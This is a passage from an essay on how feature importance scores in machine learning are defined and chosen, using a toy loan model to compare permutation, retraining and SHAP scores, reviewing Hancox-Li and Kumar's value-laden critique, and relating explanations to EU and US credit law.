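The replies therefore justify using axioms, but not recommending one method for everyone because it alone satisfies them. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums, where completeness is suitable because people use the number itself and not just a label. A customer who receives an itemised premium can reasonably expect the items to add up to the total. The claimant with an expiring certificate instead needs to know how much losing it would cost. The costs of losing each certificate add up to 200 at the strict office and 0 at the lenient one, although both offices pay 100. No single set of scores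 can give the claimant those costs and also satisfy efficiency, so this part of Hancox-Li and Kumar's criticism would hold even if every axiom were beyond dispute.

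## Are these choices value judgements, and are they hidden?

Hancox-Li and Kumar write that in traditional statistics, analysts usually measured importance to decide which variables to keep, hoping that a simpler model would come closer to describing something real. An analyst might assume that a patient's risk was a weighted sum of measurements, test each weight, and drop the variables whose weights could easily be zero. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, proposed measuring importance by lost accuracy instead, a measure that makes sense even if nobody believes the model resembles nature.

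### From true models to lost accuracy

Breiman divided statisticians into two cultures. The first, which he said included 98 per cent of them, assumes that a particular kind of random process produced the data and then estimates its parameters. The second treats the process as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts well.

To show what the second culture could offer, he analysed the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each. Predicting that everyone survives is wrong 20.6 per cent of the time. Logistic regression was wrong 17.4 per cent of the time, and variables 7 and 11 stood out by their standardised weights. But a logistic regression with only those two variables was wrong 22.9 per cent of the time, which is worse than using no variables. A random forest was wrong 12.3 per cent of the time, and variables 12 and 17 stood out when he shuffled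 its inputs. A forest with either of these alone was wrong 14.3 per cent of the time, and one with both did no better, because the two variables were near-substitutes, like the lender's income records.

Bradley Efron, who had analysed the same data years before, asked in a published comment in what sense any of these variables was "important" or "not important". Breiman replied that the question had puzzled him too, and that importance did not yet have a satisfactory theoretical definition. He suggested that a variable might count as important if deleting it seriously reduced accuracy, but saw that deleting one of two highly correlated variables would reduce it little. His random forests shuffled variables instead of deleting them, and so picked out both variables in the correlated pair, 12 and 17. His software's measure therefore disagreed with his suggested definition about these two variables.

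Another commentator, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, liked the new measure but doubted that anyone could really measure importance. He expected that for any accurate model in which x1 was important, someone could use other inputs to build an equally accurate model in which x1 was unimportant. He also suggested building models in which no variable was much more important than the rest, because any variable's relationship to repayment might change. For that purpose, a high importance score is a sign that the model may rely too heavily on one variable.

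Hancox-Li and Kumar read both comments as arguments against Breiman's conception, and as signs that the field could have taken a more pluralistic path. This reading fits Efron's comment better than Hoadley's. Efron wrote that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. The post office, he said, is happy with any method that reads handwritten addresses, but most statistical surveys ultimately aim to identify causes.

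They also make Breiman sound less interested in understanding than he was. They quote him as saying that the goal is accurate information, and that interpretability is a secondary goal "that can be finessed". The first remark comes from a passage on getting information about how predictors and outcomes are related. The second comes from a different passage, about stock prediction and credit rating, and follows a story about a fund manager who kept clients happy by showing them simple trees fitted to a neural network. Breiman thought that accurate models gave more reliable information about the process behind the data, so he valued prediction partly as evidence about the world.

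### Where the preference for prediction came from

*How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)* (Jones, 2018) places Breiman in a longer history of instrumentalism, the view that a theory or model is a tool for making predictions and need not describe reality. Jones traces the instrumentalism of modern data science to work at the edges of academic statistics, much of it paid for by military and intelligence agencies. In the early 1960s, for example, engineers at the electronics company Philco worked for the US Army on recognising features in photographs. Breiman spent part of the 1970s predicting air pollution for the Environmental Protection Agency and identifying ships for what he called "spook agencies". By the late 1990s, researchers had found that combining many models could greatly improve predictions but made the result almost impossible to understand. This improvement strengthened the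 preference for prediction over interpretation.

Jones does not discuss variable importance, but Hancox-Li and Kumar argue that the same preference shaped permutation importance. They say Breiman could settle for simulating a variable's removal because he did not intend to remove it.

They call the rise of this preference historically contingent, meaning that it could easily have gone otherwise. Jones's history gives some reason to doubt this. Vladimir Vapnik, who worked at a Soviet research institute in the 1960s and 1970s, also came to favour models that predict well over models of how the data arose, and he described this approach as instrumentalist. If researchers under two very different political systems reached similar views while struggling with similar data, the data may have influenced those views as much as the researchers' funders did.

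Even an accidental origin would not show that a definition is value-laden. Emanuel Parzen, who also commented on Breiman's paper, mentioned that Student's t-test began as a way to make better Guinness. The test is now used in many sciences unrelated to brewing. Units of length also have accidental origins, but converting feet to metres never changes which of two objects is longer.

The history of a choice matters more if the rejected alternatives would have led to different conclusions. This applies to feature importance, because permutation scores can't be converted into retraining scores, and the two can rank features differently. But a critic who calls the choice a value judgement still has to show that evidence did not settle it.

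### From conflicting rankings to values

The argument that it did not, and could not, has three steps:

1. Several coherent definitions of importance rank the same features differently.
2. The data do not determine which definition is correct.
3. Anyone who picks one therefore relies on something else, usually a purpose, and purposes depend on what people prize.

The loan model is a good test of the second step because we already know its formula, every type of applicant and every true score. Shuffling still ranks bankruptcy first under squared error and income first under absolute error, and more data would not resolve the disagreement. Squared error counts one miss of 60 points as sixty times as bad as sixty misses of one point, while absolute error counts them as equally bad. Someone has to decide which measure is closer to what they care about.

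The choice of error measure need not be a moral decision. A lender might choose squared error because large errors are a sign of a faulty model, which is an epistemic reason, or because they harm applicants, which is a moral one, and the feature ranking would be the same either way.

Evidence is much more useful once someone has settled on a purpose. Suppose the lender buys each record from a different supplier and wants to know which one it can stop buying. Retraining importance correctly shows that it can do without x1. Permutation importance gives x1 a score of 50, which would lead the lender to keep paying for it. The lender's preference for saving money is a value, but whether a score helps it do so is a matter of fact.

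### The reply that these are different questions

A sceptic can accept all three steps and deny that they show anything interesting. Permutation importance under squared error measures how much the mean squared error rises when someone shuffles one column. For bankruptcy the rise is 71.28, whether a bank, a regulator or a bankrupt applicant calculates it. The SHAP value of −59.4 describes one applicant compared with the average, and is just as factual. The two numbers seem to conflict only because analysts call both of them "importance". If analysts said exactly what they had measured, they could disagree only about which question to study, and choosing a question does not make the findings value-laden.

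Menon and Stegenga gave this kind of answer about measures of poverty. It works even better for feature importance, because "importance" carries much less moral weight than "poverty", which implies that something is bad. Raskutti and colleagues' separate definitions of irrelevance also make the sceptic's advice easier to follow.

The reply is right that a person's values do not change how much the loss rises after a feature is shuffled. But it depends on analysts stating which question they are asking, and a lot of software makes it easy to skip that step.

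### When software leaves out the question

In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, a trained random forest stores impurity scores, scaled to add up to 1, under the name "feature_importances_". For the loan model they would be about 0.59 for bankruptcy and 0.21 for each income record. The documentation explains how the library calculates the scores, but an analyst can easily turn them into a bar chart labelled only "importance". Someone reading the chart would not learn that the scores come from squared errors, that the income records share credit, or that the lender could delete either one without making the predictions worse. They may also not realise that using the default scores meant choosing what the features are important for.

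Hancox-Li and Kumar connect this to a general principle of programming, that good software usually hides its workings behind a simple interface so that people can use it without understanding every detail. They argue that hiding the details of an explanation method is not neutral, because researchers disagree about the merits of those details. They also doubt that a method can be moved to a new setting as though the setting made no difference.

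SHAP's software reports attributions for classification models in log odds. An attribution of +1 on this scale raises a probability of 50 per cent to 73 per cent, but raises a probability of 1 per cent to only 2.7 per cent. Two people could therefore see bars of the same length for very different changes in probability.

Whether these choices are hidden depends on who is looking. The software's developer knows them and an analyst can find them in the manual, but someone who sees only the chart can't tell they were made. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, proposes two conditions for scientists' control over their tools, both matters of degree. Scientists should be able to establish that a tool meets the standards of their field, and to trace how it produces its results. Importance software does fairly well on the second condition if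 its code and documentation are public. It does worse on the first, because a biologist who doesn't know what a score measures can't judge whether it is the right score for biology.

Ratti also argues that using machine learning can lead scientists into subtle methodological commitments that affect the aims of their science. Default importance scores could have this effect. A research group that set out to find the causes of a disease might instead report which measurements were useful in a random forest.

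Better labels would reveal most of what is now hidden. But developers would still have to choose which score to calculate by default, and many users will never look at any other.

### What Hancox-Li and Kumar argue

Hancox-Li and Kumar argue that popular feature importance methods carry values that conflict with a pluralistic, contextual and interactive view of knowledge. They criticize developers and users for often failing to acknowledge that these methods are partial, but they do not consider it a fault in itself that a method carries values.

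They support this with three detailed cases. Developers call axioms desirable without saying for whom, researchers prefer to explain a model apart from the setting in which people use it, and software hides disputed choices. The software case is the best evidence that choices are hidden, but it is the least specific to feature importance, since programmers try to make almost all software modular.

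The view of knowledge they defend comes from feminist epistemology, which studies how gender and social position affect what people know and whose knowledge others take seriously. Donna Haraway argues that no single perspective is complete, a view known as situated knowledge, and calls the claim to see from nowhere a "god trick". Some opinions can still be better than others on this view. Sandra Harding, another philosopher in this tradition, holds that some accounts are "less false" than others.

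Standpoint theorists also argue that people with little power can sometimes give more accurate and complete accounts than powerful people. In the loan case, someone with several casual jobs may know that the lender's records list their steady earnings as unstable. None of the importance scores for x1 would reveal this, because they are all calculated from the record as it stands. Hancox-Li and Kumar therefore want the people affected by a model to help design its explanations. They also recommend testing explanations on real problems with particular audiences, and building interfaces that show several explanations of a model and how they differ.

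Critics have questioned the foundations of this approach. The philosopher Louise Antony described a "bias paradox". If every perspective is partial, it is hard to say what is wrong with the partial perspective of a field dominated by men. Antony treated this as an empirical matter, because some biases help people find the truth and others get in the way. Susan Haack objected to letting political aims influence what people accept as true, an understandable worry given the history of Soviet genetics. Others have asked for evidence that less powerful people know better. The casual worker is well placed to correct the income record but has no obvious advantage in judging whether Shapley values suit a random forest. Standpoint theorists can accept this, since they need not claim that less powerful people know better on every subject.

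Feminists disagree about instrumentalism. Hancox-Li and Kumar say that it may be neither particularly feminist nor anti-feminist, and they cite work suggesting that opposing it could be unhelpful for feminist goals.

Much of their case does not depend on feminist epistemology. David Cox, a leading mainstream statistician, wrote in his comment on Breiman's paper that statisticians had not distinguished clearly between kinds of application because they wanted to stress generality. He would rather have a rough answer to the right question than an exact answer to the wrong one. Feminist epistemologists also ask who gets to decide which question is right.

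Some of Hancox-Li and Kumar's recommendations would suit only certain audiences. To stop data scientists from trusting charts too much, they suggest designs that have no single authoritative reading, and mention an artwork in which a plant's shape showed how often different kinds of email arrived. But a rejected loan applicant needs a plain reason, and a deliberately ambiguous chart would make the decision harder to contest. They also advise judging an explanation by its audience, which would rule out such a chart for the applicant.

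### Does the same argument apply to whole-model and single-prediction importance?

Hancox-Li and Kumar mention the difference between whole-model and single-prediction importance in one sentence, but do not argue that choosing between them involves values. An argument like theirs could start with the loan model, where income ranks first for the portfolio under absolute error but bankruptcy ranks first for a bankrupt applicant. The whole-model score summarises 1,000 people in three numbers but misrepresents ten of them. The attribution describes one person accurately but may be no use for the next. Two of Kuhn's values, scope and accuracy, therefore favour different definitions, and we cannot determine from the data how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

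The sceptic's reply is strongest here. A lender has to choose between marginal and conditional attributions for the same space in an applicant's letter, but it can publish both whole-model and single-prediction scores without contradiction. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, similarly suggests that local explanations may complement global understanding, for example by drawing attention to unusual cases that a summary would miss.

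But sometimes people receive only one of them, and then the choice does reflect what someone values. If the lender sends a rejected applicant its portfolio ranking, it is putting its own convenience ahead of explaining that person's case accurately. If a regulator receives 1,000 individual explanations and no summary, it may overlook a pattern that affects a whole group.

However, single-prediction scores can neglect people's circumstances, and whole-model scores can take them into account. Hancox-Li and Kumar's criticism that researchers neglect the realities of borrowers' lives is aimed at a method that explains individual loan applications. In Merrick and Taly's hiring model, the explanations for successful men made sex look unimportant, so someone looking for discrimination would learn more by comparing all the applicants. People's political values therefore don't necessarily determine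 which kind of score they need.

So only a modest form of the argument succeeds. Choosing between the two kinds of importance is a value judgement when one has to be used in place of the other, and we can't tell from the definition alone which value is involved.

### Legitimate and misleading distortions

A choice can depend on values and still be a good one. Every importance score simplifies, so users need a way to tell useful simplifications from misleading ones. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) takes a method for this from the philosophy of science, where an idealisation is a deliberate distortion in a theory or model. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely assumes that gas particles don't interact. At low pressure and high temperature, their interactions have almost no effect on the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, so leaving them out makes it easier to see what does affect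 it.

Sullivan contrasts this with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and they later dropped the assumption.

Sullivan evaluates an explanation method by first identifying the purpose of the explanation. The next steps are to establish what kind of idealisation the method uses, what justifies it, and whether the method passes a test based on that justification. The last step is to check whether users understand the explanation's purpose and limits. Sullivan applies this to LIME and SHAP, assuming they are meant to use "minimalist" idealisation, which distorts only what makes no difference to the result. One way to check this is to remove the features marked as irrelevant in an explanation and see whether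 the model still makes the same decision.

Suppose the lender approves scores of at least 50, and LIME lists only the bankruptcy for the applicant who also has a stable income. Setting both income records to 0 lowers the score from 10 to 0, but the lender still refuses the application. The explanation is therefore adequate as an account of the decision but not of the score.

Suppose a summary of the whole model lists only income, the top feature under absolute error. If the lender treats everyone as never having been bankrupt, its decision stays the same for 99 per cent of applicants. Sullivan considers a version of the test in which an explanation needs to succeed only with some minimum probability. With a minimum of 95 per cent, the summary would pass, although it fails for every applicant the lender refused. Whoever sets the minimum therefore decides how many people an explanation may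 fail, and perhaps which ones.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP often fail as minimalist idealisations, but the evidence is indirect. For example, in one study the best method for imitating a model agreed with it only about 85 per cent of the time, and attacks have hidden a model's most influential feature from both LIME and SHAP. Agreement over all inputs is a harsh test for LIME, which tries to match a model only near one input. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had carried out the removal test. Sullivan also suggests that several methods used together might meet a different standard, although multiple explanations can confuse users.

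Idealisations in the natural sciences usually give up details to reach something general. Sullivan points out that many methods for explaining single predictions do the reverse and distort a model's general behaviour to describe one case. This may be a legitimate new practice, but developers can't justify it just by pointing to idealisations like the ideal gas law.

Oh offers a more optimistic defence, restricted to science. Oh argues that an explanation can be approximate if its limits are stated and researchers test what it suggests. In Oh's main example, researchers trained models to detect type 2 diabetes from images of pancreatic tissue and used explanation methods to see which parts of the images mattered. This led them to measure the distance between fat cells and the clusters of cells that produce insulin. After adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, they found that the distance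 was significantly shorter in people with diabetes.

In research like this, a poorly chosen definition of importance may do little lasting harm, because the finding rests on the later measurements. Researchers could still miss something, though, because they are less likely to investigate a feature with a low score. A rejected loan applicant is in a worse position, because nobody follows the explanation with an experiment. Oh leaves ethical questions aside and acknowledges that the defence relies on one case study. The defence also has no measure yet of how closely an explanation must match the truth.

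### Assumptions about what an explanation is

Methods can also differ in what their inventors took an explanation to be. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods into four philosophical groups on this basis. In its account, plain gradients assume that a complete explanation exists in the model and that calculus can reveal it. LIME and SHAP assume that an explanation exists but that people can study it only from a particular viewpoint. Layer-wise relevance propagation treats explanations as products of human understanding. Integrated gradients assumes that explanations are valid only relative to a baseline. Mattioli and colleagues warn that comparing methods from different groups may be difficult or meaningless.

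The loan model gives a reason to doubt this warning. If the baseline is the average applicant, integrated gradients gives every applicant the same attributions as SHAP with marginal replacement. Both methods compare the applicant with something else, so it is hard to see why only one should count as relative. The groups may reflect how inventors defended their methods more than what the methods calculate. Mattioli and colleagues partly allow for this, since they accept that later work can justify a method differently.

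An assumption about the nature of explanations is also different from a value. Two people could agree that explanations exist independently of human minds and still disagree about whether a short one is better than a complete one. The connection with values is clearest for layer-wise relevance propagation, whose inventors supported it mainly with images that looked convincing. Judging a method this way rewards agreement with human expectations, even when the network doesn't work the way people expect.

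Some researchers hope to avoid such problems through mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal parts of a network. Mattioli and colleagues examine one method of this kind. They say that it treats a network's own connections as the only real explanation, but that researchers still see those connections from a limited viewpoint, one neuron or feature at a time. Researchers who look inside a model therefore still have many choices to make. For example, Xie and Al-Moubayed's results for GPT-2 might have been different if they had counted other patterns of activity as features or compared a pair of words other than "wonderful" and "awful".

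## Whose questions does each definition answer?

The right definition of importance may depend on who uses the scores and what they want to find out. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, divide the audience for explanations into developers, who build and debug a model; operators, such as bankers, who use its outputs to make decisions; validators, such as auditors; and subjects, such as customers, whom the decisions affect. In their view, whole-model methods typically suit developers and validators, while single-case methods suit operators and subjects.

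This division is too coarse for feature importance, because definitions at the same level can disagree. It also counts researchers as developers, whose goal is to improve a model, so it leaves out scientists who want to learn about the world. Dhar and colleagues illustrated their framework with an imagined case and did not test it on users.

### A developer looking for faults

A developer wants to know where the model makes errors and which inputs are responsible. Loss-based scores suit this question because they compare predictions with true outcomes. In the faulty loan model, for example, the error shows in birth month's negative retraining score but not in its large SHAP values, which a useful feature could also have.

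Suppose instead that the formula is correct but bankruptcy records stop arriving, so every new applicant has x3 = 0. One applicant in 100 now gets a score 60 points too high. The permutation importance of x3 falls from 71.28 to 0, because shuffling a column of zeros changes nothing. But if the SHAP software still compares applicants with the old records, every applicant gets a SHAP value of +0.6 for bankruptcy, and the average absolute value falls only from 1.188 to 0.6. Income still ranks first with 5, so the chart looks much as it did before. Counting the bankruptcies in the new records would reveal the fault faster than either score.

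In a 2020 study of SHAP users, Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists can miss even obvious problems when they rely on such charts. Hancox-Li and Kumar cite this study.

In *Position*, a more recent paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used an explanation method. Fifteen said the explanations had helped significantly, and 11 said they had helped moderately. But 15 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either assumed that the explanation matched the model's behaviour or not tested whether it did.

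The survey therefore shows that people find these tools useful, but not that their judgment is correct. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied users may have been more likely to take part, and that people in the 2020 study were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a blog post about the paper, Srinivas (2026) adds that respondents had no way to quantify the benefits.

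### A scientist studying the world

A scientist wants to know whether a measurement carries information about an outcome, and whether it adds to what the other measurements provide. Scoring each feature alone addresses the first question, and retraining importance addresses the second. Permutation importance addresses neither. It gives x2 an importance of zero, which could lead a scientist to dismiss a record that predicts the true scores as well as x1 does.

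Cickovic and Serafino used a standard close to the scientist's in their simulations. When features were correlated, the methods often pushed one of the three strongest features far down the ranking or out of the top ten, and frequently promoted features with little or no effect. A scientist normally has one dataset, not 500 simulated ones, and would have no way to tell that this had happened.

They suggest grouping related features and reporting importance for each group. This works well in the loan model. For an applicant with a stable income, the two income records together get +5 under both marginal and conditional replacement, so the dispute about how to divide the credit disappears. But someone has to choose the groups, and Cickovic and Serafino acknowledge that this can become a research task in itself when many variables are correlated. It would be one for Efron's cancer data, which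 has 6,033 genes.

Many people who use attribution methods have a question like the scientist's. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 20 of the 34 respondents wanted to understand patterns in data and 24 used feature attribution, so at least ten had that goal and used attribution in the same project. Whether attribution suited the goal depends on which technique they used, and the 24 named 16 different ones.

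### An auditor checking for discrimination

An auditor may want to know whether one group gets worse results than another, and which inputs account for the difference. Suppose half of the lender's applicants are women, 40 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men have a stable income, and bankruptcy is equally common in both groups. Women then score 2 points lower on average, even though sex is not an input to the model.

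The usual whole-model ranking would not reveal this, because it averages absolute SHAP values, and the average for income is 5 for both women and men. If the auditor keeps the signs, income averages −1 for women and +1 for men, while bankruptcy averages zero for both, so income accounts for the whole gap of 2 points. This follows from the efficiency axiom. Each person's attributions add up to their score, so the differences in average attributions between the groups add up to the difference in their average scores.

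The auditor still has to decide whether to compare scores or decisions. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 50, it approves 99 per cent of both women and men. If it raises the cut-off to 65, it approves 39.6 per cent of women and 59.4 per cent of men. The score attributions are the same in both cases.

The law can also change which question an auditor needs to answer. According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, this US credit regulation no longer includes an "effects test" as of 21 July 2026. The test, also known as disparate impact, covered practices that look neutral but put a protected group at a disadvantage. An auditor who applies only this regulation now has less reason to measure the gap that income produces and more reason to ask whether the lender used sex itself. Marginal attributions suit that question, although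 they can miss a stand-in for sex. Other laws may still require the auditor to look at the gap.

Cickovic and Serafino, who work in the Bank of England's model review division but write in a personal capacity, suggest relying less on attributions and examining how outputs change when the inputs are varied in a structured way. This helps an auditor because each result describes something the model actually does. The auditor would still need to choose realistic variations, which is the same problem on which marginal and conditional replacement differ.

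### A person refused a loan

A rejected applicant wants to know why the lender refused, and often what would have to be different for the lender to approve. A ranking of features for the whole model answers neither question, and an attribution of the applicant's score answers only part of the first.

Consider an applicant who has been bankrupt and has no stable income. The score is 0, and compared with the average applicant the SHAP values are −5 for x1, 0 for x2 and −59.4 for x3. These numbers don't depend on the lender's cut-off, but the answer to the applicant's question does:

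| What would be different | New score | Approved at a cut-off of 50? | Approved at a cut-off of 65? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable income | 10 | No | No |
| No bankruptcy | 60 | Yes | No |
| Both | 70 | Yes | Yes |

Income did not affect the refusal if the cut-off was 50, but with a cut-off of 65 the applicant would have needed both a stable income and a record without a bankruptcy for approval. A letter listing the two negative attributions would be the same in either case.

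The lender can partly fix this by explaining the decision instead of the score. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the SHAP values at a cut-off of 50 are −0.99 for bankruptcy and 0 for income. At a cut-off of 65, they are about −0.25 for each. These values correctly show which records mattered, but the applicant would still have to guess whether changing one record would be enough.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Dhar and colleagues recommend counterfactuals for the people affected by decisions. They list SHAP, LIME and gradient methods as best suited to developers and validators, even though they generally advise that single-case methods suit the people affected.

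An applicant may be unable to act on a reason even when it is correct. Hancox-Li and Kumar take this point from Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan. Some of the factors that an explanation highlights are physically impossible to change, such as a past bankruptcy, and others depend on a person's surroundings. The same factors might still help a data scientist decide which features to keep in the model.

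Counterfactuals don't avoid this problem by themselves. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a counterfactual can describe a model perfectly and still be useless because it requires someone to change their age. But a reason can be useful even if the applicant can't change it. If the bankruptcy belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant needs to know that the lender counted it.

### What EU law requires

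Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. According to the text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the right applies to decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the law firm Cobalt, the high-risk rules cover systems that assess creditworthiness.

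This right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect in July, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems but not the chapter that contains Article 86. The Council of the European Union (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

A rejected applicant may not be able to use the right yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk have been postponed until 2 December 2027. Even after that date, the Act will generally cover a private lender's existing system only if its design changes significantly, so a lender that keeps its current design might owe no explanation under Article 86.

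Some applicants already have a right to an explanation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, when a decision about them is automated. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right. The main ruling on the GDPR right is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A company had used an algorithm to rate a woman as too financially unreliable for a phone contract, and it refused to explain the result, partly to protect its trade secrets.

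The Court of Justice held that a company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. Merely handing over an algorithm does not meet this requirement. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

SHAP values can help with the first part of this. With marginal replacement they correctly show that the lender did not use x2, while with conditional replacement they would include x2 among the reasons. But neither version directly shows the applicant how a change in the data would have affected the decision. A counterfactual is better for that.

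Article 86 also requires an explanation of the system's role, such as whether an employee reviewed the score before the lender refused. No attribution contains this information. BEUC, Europe's main consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations should also enable people to recognise and complain about breaches of the law, including biased data and a lack of human oversight. BEUC wants official guidelines on this, and wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked.

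BEUC's standard is an advocacy group's reading of the law, and regulators may require less. Still, attributions alone probably don't satisfy Article 86 or the GDPR ruling. Günther and colleagues prove that attributions give little information about complex models without further guarantees, and from this they reach a similar conclusion about Article 86.

### What US law requires

US lenders have a more specific duty. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender's statement of reasons for refusing credit to be specific and to indicate the principal reasons. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) does not require a fixed number of reasons, but it advises in its official commentary that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

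This duty still applies in December 2026, although the guidance around it has changed. In 2022, the CFPB issued a circular on complex algorithms, which the law firm Krieg DeVault summarises as confirming that lenders who use AI must still disclose the specific principal reasons for a refusal. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but this did not repeal the regulation. The final rule that the CFPB (2026) issued in April ended the effects test and also covers the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, but it leaves the duty to give reasons in place.

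Attributions fit this duty better than they fit the European ones, because they rank the records that lowered a score. For a bankrupt applicant with a stable income, the principal reason is bankruptcy, with an attribution of −59.4. A lender can still produce a misleading letter by choosing an unhelpful comparison. If it compares a bankrupt applicant who lacks a stable income with other bankrupt applicants, whose average score is 5, income gets −5 and bankruptcy gets 0. The letter would then mention only income, even though a stable income would not have changed the decision at either cut-off.

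A lender could avoid this by testing each listed reason against the decision. At a cut-off of 50, removing the bankruptcy reverses the refusal, but adding a stable income does not. At 65, neither change reverses it alone, so the lender would have to test the two together. With dozens of features, there may be many such combinations, and the lender would need to decide which ones to include in the letter.

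### Who chooses the definition

The developer, scientist and auditor can choose their own definition if they have access to the model and the data. A rejected applicant usually receives whatever the lender's analysts have chosen, often for convenience. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 18 of the 34 respondents picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 because it was popular. Only ten mentioned rigorous research supporting the method, and only three said their project aimed to comply with regulations.

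Software defaults matter more when people choose this way. In the loan model, an analyst who plotted scikit-learn's built-in scores would rank bankruptcy first, while one who used SHAP's standard ranking would rank income first. They could work for the same lender and study the same applicants without ever discussing what they meant by importance.

Defaults also determine smaller choices that users may not know how to make. Nine respondents found it unclear how to set a method's parameters, and eight did not know which method to choose. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that it isn't clear what aspect of an explanation LIME's neighbourhood setting, which determines how much weight altered copies of an input receive, is supposed to control. Telling users to choose it carefully would therefore not help them much.

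A fixed default does make it harder to pick a flattering score afterwards. A lender accused of relying too heavily on income could truthfully report permutation importance under squared error, which ranks bankruptcy first. If critics thought it relied too heavily on bankruptcy, the lender could switch to absolute error. A regulator could prevent this by specifying the definition in advance, and would then have to defend its choice publicly.

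### One score or several

An analyst who reports several scores relies less on any one definition. But when Moshkovitz and colleagues asked about difficulties, 15 of the 34 respondents mentioned explaining results to end users, and adding more numbers could make this harder. Even the developers Okeson and colleagues interviewed worried about the time needed to compare four rankings. A developer or auditor can investigate a disagreement between scores, but an applicant who receives two conflicting lists has no way to do so. The CFPB's advice about listing more than four reasons suggests that even one long list can be too much.

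Labelling each score with the question it answers might reduce the confusion. For an applicant with a stable income, x1 has a retraining importance of 0 and a SHAP value of +5. These seem to contradict each other when both are labelled "importance". They are easier to reconcile if the first is labelled "how much worse predictions would be if the lender stopped collecting this record" and the second "how far this record moved your score from the average".

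Only a user study could show whether labels like these work, and such studies are uncommon in machine learning research. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77 per cent as proposing a new method, 11 per cent as including a user study and 11 per cent as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. These figures are approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' on 22 of the 25 they checked. The count also left out research on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.
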